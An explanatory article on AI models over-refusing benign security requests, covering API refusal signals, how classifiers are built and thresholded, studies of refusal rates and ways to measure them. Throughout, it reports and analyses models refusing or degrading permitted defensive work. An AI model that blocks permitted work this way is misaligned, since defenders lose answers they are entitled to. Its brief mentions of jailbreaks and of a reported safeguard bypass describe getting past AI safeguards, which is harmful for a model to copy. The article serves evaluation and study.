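# Over-refusal on benign security text, and how to detect and handle the missing outputs

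## What a withheld answer is and where it comes from

Over-refusal, or false refusal, occurs when a model withholds an answer to a request that its developer's own policy would allow. It usually happens because a harmless request resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which sounds violent but only asks how to stop a program. Such wording is common in security work because defenders write about attacks in much the same terms as attackers do.

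Suppose a security team uses a script to send 200 published vulnerability reports to a language model overnight for short summaries. In the morning, the log shows 200 completed calls and no errors, but the spreadsheet has 188 summaries and 12 blank cells. Nobody asked for anything dangerous, and the summaries were meant for the people who patch the servers. The numbers are invented, but Сизов (2026) reported a real complaint of this kind in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable in June 2026, Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's security group X-Force, objected that it refused even to read a blog post.

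The prompt is the text the script sends to the model, here an instruction plus one report. It goes through an API, the interface one program uses to call another, and the reply comes back as a structured record containing the generated text and some fields about the call. One of these fields, the stop reason, records whether generation ended normally, at a length limit or by refusal. An evaluation sends prompts and collects replies in the same way, but it uses a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. The harness is the software that sends the items, collects the answers and scores them. The reports are benign security text, which means prompts or documents that discuss attacks, malware or vulnerabilities but have a harmless purpose and likely effect.

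### Where the answer stops

An answer can stop at three points along this route, and the caller sees something different at each one. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a documentation page for developers who use the Claude models, lists all three.

Input validation happens before the model does any work. The server checks the request and, if it fails, returns HTTP error 400, which means the server will not process the request. Most client software treats this as a failure, so the script halts or writes a line in the error log. The checks Anthropic lists here concern input and copyright. A vulnerability report is more likely to fail them because of its format than its subject.

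A safety classifier is a separate system that reads the prompt or the output and can stop the response. When it does this on the Claude API, the response still has the HTTP status code 200, which means success, and only the stop reason marks it as a refusal. The example in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* contains no text. The 12 blank cells probably came from refusals of this kind. The classifier can also stop the response after the model has begun to write. The caller may then receive a fragment, which Anthropic tells developers to discard. For a summarising job, a fragment is arguably worse than a blank, because two sentences of an intended three can look like a finished summary.

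A trained refusal is written by the model itself, in ordinary prose, because of how its developer trained it. The script handles it as a normal answer, so the spreadsheet cell is filled with an apology or a suggestion to consult a professional.

Trained refusals come in degrees. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote while defending live systems against professional attackers in a sanctioned competition. They sorted the unhelpful replies into hard refusals, which deny help and offer nothing else; soft refusals, which explain or deflect; and "degraded assistance", generic guidance that avoids any detail a defender could act on. When a reply is this generic, it is hard to tell from the text alone whether the model is holding back or has little to offer. The study's detector matched word patterns, which suits stock refusal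 phrases better than vague advice.

Other developers signal the same events differently. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the company's models with the strongest cyber capabilities, a block returns an error with the code "cyber_policy", sometimes in the middle of a stream of output. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, a single suspicious request can produce the error. Any customer whose suspicious traffic passes a threshold may also lose access temporarily, and if the customer has not given its individual users separate identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. A harmless summary could therefore fail because of a colleague's earlier requests. Success or error status is a poor guide to whether an answer was withheld for safety reasons, since a block can arrive as an error and a refusal as a successful response.

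### What over-refusal is confused with

A correct refusal of a harmful request and an over-refusal look identical in the record, so someone has to read the prompt to tell them apart. Anthropic labels both "cyber", a category it defines as requests that could enable harm, such as malware or exploit development, and it notes that benign security work can also trigger the label. Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, cyber was not one of those categories, which suggests a fair number of mistaken blocks in security, though it doesn't give a rate.

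Failures of ability can be hard to separate from refusals, even for human graders. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) graded four models' replies to 340 safe prompts by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. They counted "I don't know" replies as partial refusals, along with answers that began by refusing and answers that misread the question. One group of prompts asked for private details of fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's social security number. On that group, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8% full and 16% partial refusal. Some of that 16% may be honest answers, since the number does not exist and a model that says it doesn't know it is right. Similarly, in security, a model might reply that it cannot identify a malware family from the few lines given. That reply reflects a limit of the model or the prompt, whereas "I can't help analyse malware"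 is a refusal.

Technical faults are mostly easy to spot. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* separates errors, such as 429 for too many requests and 500 for a server fault, from the stop reasons that come with successful responses. But a successful response can still be cut off at the caller's length limit, and Claude sometimes returns an empty response with the normal stop reason, typically just after it receives the result of a tool such as a calculator. A blank cell is therefore not proof of a refusal. The cause matters when choosing a fix, because retrying often resolves a timeout, while Anthropic notes that sending a refused request to the same model again usually brings another refusal.

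### Three requests and the policies that decide them

Log4Shell, a flaw in a very common logging library, became public in December 2021. In a 2026 post on the classifiers of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorted security uses into four categories (prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign) and placed questions about historical vulnerabilities in the benign one. Blocking a request to explain how Log4Shell worked is therefore an over-refusal, even if the block is deliberate. Anthropic keeps what it calls a safety margin, which means it stops some harmless requests that it would prefer to allow so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company calls these blocks false positives.

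The second request is to analyse a malware sample to find out what the program does, which servers it contacts and how to recognise it. The same post lists malware reverse engineering as benign but prohibits improving, modifying or debugging malware, and real work can involve both. If a sample crashes on the test machine and an analyst asks the model to get it running so they can observe it, that is arguably a request for debugging. By October the wording had changed again. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which offers vetted professionals looser classifiers, warns that for everyone else malware analysis "may be interrupted". This reads more as a warning about over-refusals than as a new prohibition, but a strict reader could take it as a prohibition.

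The third request is for a working exploit, a program that makes use of a flaw to break in, for a test that the owner of the system has authorised. How far this lies from ordinary defensive work is clear from a graded example by Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. Each step adds to the one before:

- Scanning a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack.
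- Scanning it for common security flaws contributes a little.
- Writing an exploit for whatever turns up is a meaningful part of an attack.
- Finding targets on the internet and running the exploit against them is nearly all of one.

When an authorised tester asks for an exploit, whether a refusal is a mistake depends on which policy it is judged against. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does not prohibit security testing with the system owner's permission, and it notes that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Anthropic's post on Fable 5 classifies exploit development as high-risk dual use, which the company expects to block until it can better restrict access to people it trusts. The same refusal is therefore an over-refusal under the *Usage Policy* but correct under the classifier policy in that post. At OpenAI, the answer depends on the account, because the company reduces refusals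 for exploit development only for organisations that have passed a separate approval for its Daybreak Red tier and switched the setting on.

Sources disagree about what a refusal decision should rest on. The Fable 5 post distinguishes a legitimate penetration test from a break-in by who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Linder and colleagues argue, in effect, that a stated purpose is worth little because anyone can type one. They asked three leading models to search cloud storage for files that seemed to hold passwords and then clear the audit logs. All three refused the request with one preamble and complied with the same request with another. Linder and colleagues would judge the technical content instead. But an authorised exploit and a criminal one can have identical content, so a policy based on content alone has to allow some criminal use in order to permit authorised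 work, or refuse both. Verified access tiers try to avoid this problem by establishing authorisation outside the prompt, but they don't help an evaluator on an ordinary account.

A count of over-refusals needs to state the policy it is measured against, along with the model, the access level and the date, because policies change quickly. Anthropic had aimed to keep Claude Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but it let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities at every access level. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the next version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Even a refusal that follows the policy leaves an output missing from the data, such as the exploit an authorised tester asked for.

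### Why a blank can cost more than an error

Silently missing output is an answer that was withheld, emptied or weakened while the pipeline recorded the call as successful. A missing summary is harder to catch than a wrong one. An engineer who knows the software may notice a wrong version number, and a reviewer who samples 20 summaries may draw a bad one. A missing summary contains no errors to notice, and if the script drops empty cells before it compiles the digest, the reviewer's sample cannot include it.

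The gaps are also unlikely to be random. Suppose 30 of the 200 reports describe flaws that attackers are already using, and these reports account for 9 of the 12 blanks because they are the most explicit about attacks. The digest then shows 21 such flaws among 188 reports, about 11%, when the true figure is 15%. Even if every sentence in the digest is correct, the team underrates its exposure and leaves nine urgent flaws off its list.

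Most of the harm here comes from answers going missing without an error message. Somebody could have read through twelve visible errors in an hour. Plenty of wrong answers are worse than a blank, such as a confidently worded summary that leads the team to patch the wrong server.

The risk grows when no person reads the intermediate results. Campbell and colleagues describe an automated agent that has to detect an intrusion, analyse the malware and then harden the system. A human defender who meets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the work by hand, but the agent may fail at one step and still report the task complete, leaving the system exposed. Campbell and colleagues infer this from their results on single prompts and did not run such agents, but the failure only requires a step that accepts an empty reply.

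## Why harmless text about attacks gets blocked

Defenders have to describe attacks to stop them. Someone who finds an unfamiliar scheduled task on a server may ask a model, "How does this persistence mechanism work?" A persistence mechanism lets an intruder's program survive a restart, and an intruder who wants to build one could ask the same question. Campbell and colleagues use a similar example to show that requests with identical wording can have different purposes. Models and filters usually have only the wording to judge by, and developers use examples of harmful text to teach them what to refuse.

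### How training spreads a refusal

To teach a model to refuse, developers train it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Most of the wording in such a request is harmless. An invented example is "Write a script that copies the saved passwords from a stranger's browser without them noticing." Without the harmful part, this is a request for a script that copies saved passwords from a browser, which an administrator might need when moving staff to a new password manager. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls the remaining harmless wording a refusal trigger. Because training pairs this wording with refusals too, the model can learn to refuse harmless requests that contain it.

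To test the idea, the study used GPT-4o to strip the harmful wording from training samples and compared hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Harmless queries that the model refused lay closer to the triggers than those it answered. This is a correlation, but it fits a side effect that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes, in which strengthening a model's refusal of toxic prompts can also make it refuse far more of the harmless prompts that resemble them.

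Safety classifiers can inherit the same habits, because developers often build them from language models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier from several starting points and got the best results from a base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. They suspect that assistant training leaves behind broad associations, such as treating all talk of explosives as harmful, that interfere with a narrower definition of harm.

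### How developers build a classifier

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For their chemical weapons classifier, the harmful list included purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list included school chemistry and hacking into a computer system. Hacking counted as harmless because the classifier covered only chemical weapons. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for the items on both lists. The researchers made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. They trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers.

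The output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), estimating whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. The system stops the answer the first time the score passes a threshold, and it can't reverse that decision. A long answer, such as a thorough malware write-up, therefore has more chances to be stopped than a short one.

The harmless list matters as much as the harmful one. When Sharma and colleagues left out the training data generated from the harmless list, the classifier caught far fewer attacks at the same limit on false alarms. In early experiments, they also reduced false alarms by adding to that list categories that a previous version had wrongly blocked. Anthropic later narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in a similar way.

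Running a large classifier over every conversation takes a lot of compute, so newer systems work in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic tested on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the model already computes while generating its answer, so it adds almost no compute. If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which judges the output together with the prompt. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

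In a two-stage system, the first stage can raise more false alarms because it only sends text on to the second. But the probe still has more than half the weight in the final score, so a strong false alarm from it can outweigh a second score that leans slightly towards harmless. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

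These systems targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a cyber classifier with the same design, in which a probe screens all traffic and a trained language model helps decide on whatever the probe flags. To build the classifier, Anthropic started from a set of exchanges that broke its rules, added imitations of the jailbreaks it feared most, and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The classifier blocks dual-use work on purpose, and Anthropic put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, so some of the blocks that defenders complained about in June 2026 were intended.

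### The threshold and the base rate

A classifier scores text, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the system blocks it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless work. The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested favoured security so heavily that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and still blocked 95% of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14% without a classifier. The threshold accounted for only part of the improvement because the later version also had a longer list of harmless content and more training data.

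They chose the later thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed false alarms on at most 5% of single questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Most conversations in such a collection are unrelated to the filter's subject, so a low overall rate can hide a high one among specialists. If a cyber filter blocks 0.1% of all conversations, and all of those are among the 1% that concern security, it blocks one security conversation in ten.

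There is some evidence that specialists are wrongly blocked more often. The chemical-weapons classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test of much harder questions written by experts. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of security, so Sharma and colleagues attributed the mistakes mostly to the classifiers' limited ability. The 26% rate can't be assumed to hold for security text, but a detailed analysis of an exploit is probably harder to classify than a question about choosing a strong password.

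Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 security requests (0.1%) are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 950 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95% of its flags are false alarms. The table adds two variations, and all of these numbers are invented.

| Traffic and filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | False alarms among flags |
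|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% harmful; catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 95% |
| 0.1% harmful; lower threshold catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 98% |
| 1% harmful; catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 68% |

In the first row, 98% of harmless requests still go through. A developer who calls that filter accurate and a security team that says nearly every block it meets is a mistake can therefore both be right. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless requests, instead of the assumed 2%.

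In the second row, the lower threshold blocks 40 more harmful requests but also 29,970 more harmless ones, or about 750 harmless requests for each additional harmful one.

### What happened to student defenders

Campbell and colleagues found a pattern they call Defensive Refusal Bias in 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. The prompts went to three 2024 models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The models refused 291 prompts, or 12.2%, counting hard refusals, soft refusals and degraded answers. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Because the total of 2,390 covers all three models, each apparently received only some of the prompts, so differences in what the students asked may explain part of the gap.

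| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| Claims of authorisation removed by rewriting | 13.7% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Attack vocabulary means any of eleven words, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". A claim of authorisation is a phrase such as "blue team", the usual name for the defending side. Surprisingly, such a claim makes a refusal more likely. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the claim may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned that attackers often make such claims falsely.

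The comparisons are weaker than they look. Campbell and colleagues call the prompts with and without attack words semantically equivalent, but the prompts were different questions from students with different problems, so those with attack words may have been harder or riskier requests. The groups are also small. The published percentages imply that only about 120 prompts, 5% of the total, contained an attack word. The highest rate in the study, 50% for prompts with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, seems to come from about ten prompts.

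The authorisation result is also open to doubt, because the phrases that counted as a claim of authorisation included "our network" and "defender". A question about Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, would apparently qualify. The rewriting test comes closest to an experiment, but Campbell and colleagues rewrote only the prompts that a model had already refused, so the refusal rate could not rise. Models' responses vary between attempts, and some refusals might have disappeared if the researchers had sent the same prompts again. The fall from 21.8% to 13.7% amounts to roughly ten prompts.

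One rewritten prompt asked for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a student team. The study counts every refusal as a mistake because every prompt came from a sanctioned contest. But the tool would be just as useful to an attacker, and Anthropic now puts password attacks in the same blocked category as exploit development. Under such a policy, at least some of the 291 refusals would be correct.

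The study labeled replies with a pattern-matching program that counted a reply as refused if it matched a single pattern, and the patterns included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about malware may well contain either phrase, so this method probably inflates the refusal rates for the tasks and vocabulary at issue.

Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The program had marked 50% as refusals and the researchers marked 35%, with agreement on 80% of replies. These figures imply that 35 of the 100 replies the program flagged were not refusals, and that it missed 5 refusals among the other 100. The true total could still be higher than the program's count, because the program flagged only 12.2% of the full set, which left many more replies where it could miss a refusal. Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their rates are upper bounds therefore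 doesn't follow for the total. If both error rates held across the full set, the corrected total would be about 294, almost the same as the original 291. The overall rate may be about right, but the program's errors make comparisons between groups less reliable.

The best evidence about the mechanism comes from Campbell and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers to predict which prompts a model would refuse. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt ranks above a randomly chosen answered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Classifiers using attack words and claims of authorisation together scored 0.572, while those using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, scored 0.827. Refused prompts also clustered. On average, 32.7% of a refused prompt's ten nearest neighbours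 were refused too, compared with 12.3% for an answered prompt.

This suggests that the models responded more to a prompt's topic than to specific words, as we would expect if training spreads refusal to prompts that resemble harmful examples. It also helps explain why hardening has the highest refusal rate, even though a request to lock down a server needs no word like "payload". But the comparison is somewhat biased against keywords. Only 5% of the prompts contained attack words, so keywords would have scored only about 0.66 even if the models had refused every one of those prompts. The test also can't show whether refused prompts are close to harmful training examples, a question Campbell and colleagues leave open.

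*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary by the study's lead author, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and treats degraded answers as additional. The study includes degraded answers in that figure, and anyone quoting it should use the study's definition. The summary also calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data, despite the embedding result.

All three models and their refusal rates are outdated, so newer models have to be measured separately. I would still rely on the finding that refusals depend on subject matter, but treat the exact multiples as rough.

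### The case for strict filters

An attacker can type "I'm on the blue team" as easily as a defender can, so it is reasonable for a model to give the phrase little weight, but not to count it against the user.

Attackers can also split a harmful job into requests that look harmless. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an AI-assisted espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a case where safeguards on individual prompts were not enough. Someone might ask one question about how a login page works, another about reading its error messages and a third about sending many requests quickly. A filter that judges each request alone has to either let them all through or block some that look harmless. A provider can instead look for patterns across requests, which is partly why Anthropic keeps traffic to its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days. But those patterns may reveal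 an attack only after the model has helped with it.

Harm from cyberattacks is also very uneven, with a few attacks doing much of the damage. In the invented example, the stricter filter blocked about 750 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. If each block takes up ten minutes of a defender's time, defenders lose about 125 hours of work for each extra harmful request blocked. That is worthwhile if it stops an attack on a hospital, but not if it stops a teenager from defacing a website. The filter also prevents little if the attacker can get the same help from another model.

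Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests as a safety margin, partly because of jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only a little more than the filter normally allows. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when the margin is wide, these jailbreaks tend to reach requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and describes this as a tradeoff it made to release the model's other abilities widely.

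The events that followed show how strong the pressure towards caution can be. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. It found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it described the exposed behaviour as routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. One reported bypass had taken the product off the market for more than two weeks, which complaints from defenders about blocked requests could not have done.

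I find the case for strict blocking convincing for abilities that attackers can't easily get elsewhere, such as finding flaws that other models miss. The case is much weaker for summarising a published vulnerability report, because attackers can read the report themselves and blocking the summary mainly slows down the people who patch the vulnerability.

### Judging the technical content

Linder and colleagues propose that developers ignore the stated purpose and rate what a request would actually accomplish, on five properties:

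- **Offensive action contribution:** how much of an attack the model would carry out if it complied fully.
- **Offensive risk:** how much harm could follow if the user meant to attack, taking likelihood and severity together.
- **Technical complexity:** how much security expertise the answer would supply.
- **Defensive benefit:** how much the answer could improve the user's defences.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users:** how often honest users make such a request.

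Linder and colleagues illustrate the difference with two requests for ways to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco Meraki network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, puts both under the same heading, so a filter based on it would treat them alike. The researchers rate the Windows request as lower risk, less complex and more common among honest users. Administrators often set up startup scripts, and antivirus software would probably detect a malicious one. A policy using the five properties could therefore allow the Windows request and refuse the other.

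The last property accounts for the base rate. If thousands of defenders ask for something for every attacker who does, nearly every block will be a false alarm, so a developer should need a good reason to block it. A summary of a published vulnerability report would presumably do well on all five properties, since it adds little to an attack and security teams need such summaries every day.

The framework doesn't set a threshold for blocking requests, so a developer still has to decide how many blocked defenders to accept for each attacker stopped. One of its example policies allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, and Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this would block a lot of legitimate work.

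The approach is also far from a working filter. Experts assigned the ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed, for example over how much skill it takes to extract data from the file where Windows servers keep a network's password hashes. The experts found the frequency of legitimate use especially subjective, and Linder and colleagues suggest basing it on collected data instead. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary by Irregular, the company where most of the authors work, notes that practical use would need automatic labelling. A classifier trained to produce those labels would make its own errors and need its own threshold. Rating one prompt at a time can also miss a harmful request split across several prompts, since each piece can score as harmless. Linder and colleagues did not measure whether their approach reduces over-refusal. For now it is most useful for arguing about a particular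 block, because a reviewer can say which of the five ratings seems wrong, and why.

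## Measuring how often benign security text is refused

Someone choosing a model for the nightly summaries needs to know roughly how many of the 200 reports it will refuse. A small test on the team's own reports is more informative than a published refusal rate, which is rarely a good guide to that number. Evaluators have measured rates from zero to 100% for Claude Fable 5 alone, largely because they asked it to do different things.

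### Building the test

The test needs a written policy on which requests count as benign, because the measured refusal rate can depend heavily on it. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 430 pieces of vulnerable software and asked for an analysis of a flaw in each, a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration of the flaw, such as an input that crashes the program) and a working exploit. Security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how far it would take an attacker towards a usable weapon. The paper always counts analyses as safe and exploits as risky. In its main results, it also counts proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe.

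OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 5 of the analyses and every proof of concept and exploit. From those counts, its refusal rate on benign requests works out as follows:

| Proofs of concept counted as benign | Benign requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 430 | 5 (1.2%) |
| Those rated 1 or 2 | 587 | 162 (27.6%) |
| All | 860 | 435 (50.6%) |

The model's replies are the same in all three rows. Whether the 157 refused low-risk proofs of concept are over-refusals depends on what OpenAI's own policy allows.

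For the nightly summaries, the policy can simply state that summarising a published vulnerability report is benign. Harder material needs more than one judge. In the study by Saebo and colleagues, pairs of experts agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky only 82.4% of the time. An evaluator can have two people label each item and report the disputed ones separately.

The prompts should come from the work the model will do, which here means a random sample of past reports. Each report should be sent with the same attachments and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each task) as in normal use, because a classifier may read all of it. A sample of past complaints would overstate the refusal rate, because it would leave out reports that the model summarised without trouble.

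Each prompt then gets a twin that asks for the same work without the attack vocabulary. For example, if a report says that an attacker can send a malicious packet that exploits a buffer overflow and executes a payload, the twin might say that a client can send a malformed packet that makes the program write past the end of a memory area and then run instructions from the packet. Both describe the same flaw in about the same detail, and a good summary of one would also work for the other. If the model consistently refuses only the original, the wording is probably the reason.

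Twins avoid the main weakness of the competition study by Campbell and colleagues, which compared different questions from different students. But the evaluator has to write a twin for every prompt, including those the model answered. Each twin should otherwise match its prompt, including in length, format and any stated purpose, because even a sentence of context can change the results considerably. When Saebo and colleagues took a subset of 50 tasks and added a line describing the work as a lab assignment, the share of safe requests that Claude Opus 5.5 answered fell from 53.4% to 37.0%.

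The pairs that matter are those where the model refused one version and answered the other. Suppose it refuses 14 of 200 originals and 2 of the 200 twins, including one pair where it refuses both. That leaves 13 pairs where it refused only the original and one where it refused only the twin. If wording made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about twice in a thousand tests. The best estimate is that attack vocabulary accounts for 12 refusals in 200, or 6 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

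A twin of this kind keeps the original's topic, so it tests only the wording. Campbell and colleagues call attack vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal, but their embedding test suggests that the topic matters too. If the model refuses both versions, the evaluator can try a third of the same length on a different topic, such as a printer fault. Some material can't have a neutral twin. For example, removing the malicious code from a malware sample changes the task.

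### Adding harmful requests

A model that refuses nothing never over-refuses, so the test also needs requests that the model should refuse. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), refused nothing in the tests by Saebo and colleagues, exploits included. It would have come first on a test with only benign items.

Saebo and colleagues measure refusal quality, which is the share of safe requests a model answers plus the share of risky requests it refuses, minus 1. A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores 0, and one that answers every safe request and refuses every risky one scores 1. Models with similar scores can make different mistakes, so it helps to see the two rates separately. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.555 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.554, but Sol refused every risky request and about 44% of the safe ones, while Opus 4.8 answered more of both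 kinds.

The harmful items can come from public test sets, which contain plenty. OpenAI can cut off a whole organisation's access for sending such items, so the test should run under a separate user identifier.

### Running and labelling

Replies vary between attempts, so each item should be run several times. In one test for its Fable 5 system card, Anthropic ran every prompt ten times. Saebo and colleagues ran each item once, so their results can't show whether a model always refuses a request or only sometimes does. Five runs would be a reasonable compromise for most teams.

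The evaluator should also decide in advance what counts as a refusal, because the way partial answers are counted can greatly change the result. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5% of its benign prompts, implying a refusal rate of about 12.5%. On a second measure, which also gave credit for cautious partial answers, the model succeeded on 99.7%, leaving 0.3% as refusals.

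Agents take many steps, so the rule for counting refusals has to cover those that happen partway through a run. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses a different rule for each of its two benchmarks. On one, a run counts as refused only if it failed and either ended in a refusal or hit a content filter. On the other, any refusal counts, even if a later attempt produced the right answer. Either rule can be sensible, but the resulting rates aren't comparable.

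### How much a zero rules out

A refusal rate from a sample needs an interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The need is most obvious when the sample contains no refusals. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the model made no safety refusals on 200 vulnerability-fixing tasks in a test for the security company Endor Labs. The usual textbook interval, the rate plus or minus a margin, gives 0% plus or minus 0%, which wrongly implies that 200 tasks are enough to rule out any future refusal.

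The Wilson interval handles this case better. For a refusal rate *p* measured on *n* items, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. When *p* is zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). With 200 items, that is 3.84/203.84, or about 1.9%. A model with a true rate of 1.9% would refuse nearly four of the 200 reports on an average night, so Compagna's result doesn't show that a team could stop checking for gaps. Bringing the upper limit below 1% would take 381 items without a refusal.

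If all 12 blanks in the 200 reports were refusals, the same formula gives a range from 3.5% to 10.2%. It also shows that a small set of harmful items gives only a rough estimate of how often a model refuses them. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology prompts, includes 15 requests that any model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Even if a model refuses all 15, its true refusal rate could be as low as 80%. Fifteen items are therefore enough to reveal that a filter has been switched off, but too few to reveal that it misses a tenth of attacks.

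Repeated runs add less information than new items. If a classifier always blocks the same 12 of 200 reports, running the full set five times yields 60 refusals in 1,000 calls, but the sample is still only 200 reports. A cautious approach is to average the runs for each item and use the number of items as *n* when calculating the confidence interval. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so it can't be used to generalize a result from code fixes to malware analysis.

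### What the existing test sets contain

Ready-made prompt sets save work and allow comparisons with published results, but few of them contain anything like a vulnerability report. *OR-Bench* (2024), one of the largest general sets, consists of automatically generated prompts that seem harmful but aren't, such as a shop owner's question about common shoplifting methods. It counts a refusal as an over-refusal whenever a safe and plausible answer was possible, regardless of the developer's policy.

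The way a benchmark's prompts are chosen has a large effect on the measured refusal rate. Zhang and colleagues kept a prompt for *FalseReject* only if at least one model in a test pool had refused it. The same group of models then refused an average of 40.5% of *FalseReject* prompts and 6.2% of *OR-Bench* prompts. The higher figure is useful for comparing models on hard cases, but it does not measure the share of ordinary requests that a model refuses.

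For some types of prompt, the XSB set by Yuan and colleagues makes a safe request unsafe by changing as little as possible, a method worth copying. For example, a question about strangling a tangle of Christmas lights becomes one about strangling a person. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), an English and Korean version of the national-security test FORTRESS, also gives each harmful prompt a benign partner with similar keywords. The purpose changes within these pairs while the vocabulary stays much the same, whereas the neutral twins described above reword a request without changing its purpose. A model that reacts only to words will refuse both halves of a FORTRESS pair but only one half of a neutral pair. FORTRESS deals mostly with threats such as weapons and terrorism, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses it as a source of harmful prompts alongside separate benign sets.

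Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) introduced the false refusal rate for security work in *CyberSecEval 2*. They defined it as the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for a particular kind of unsafe prompt, and wrote a set of borderline security requests to measure it. Many models of the time answered most of these requests while still refusing most requests to help with attacks. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) credits them with formalising the tradeoff that later test sets adopted. *PurpCode* (2025) describes the *CyberSecEval 2* prompts as wordy and says they ask for code that could pass for malicious. It introduces a set of shorter coding prompts called XSCode. The main XSCode score also counts insecure code as a failure, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model refuses too much.

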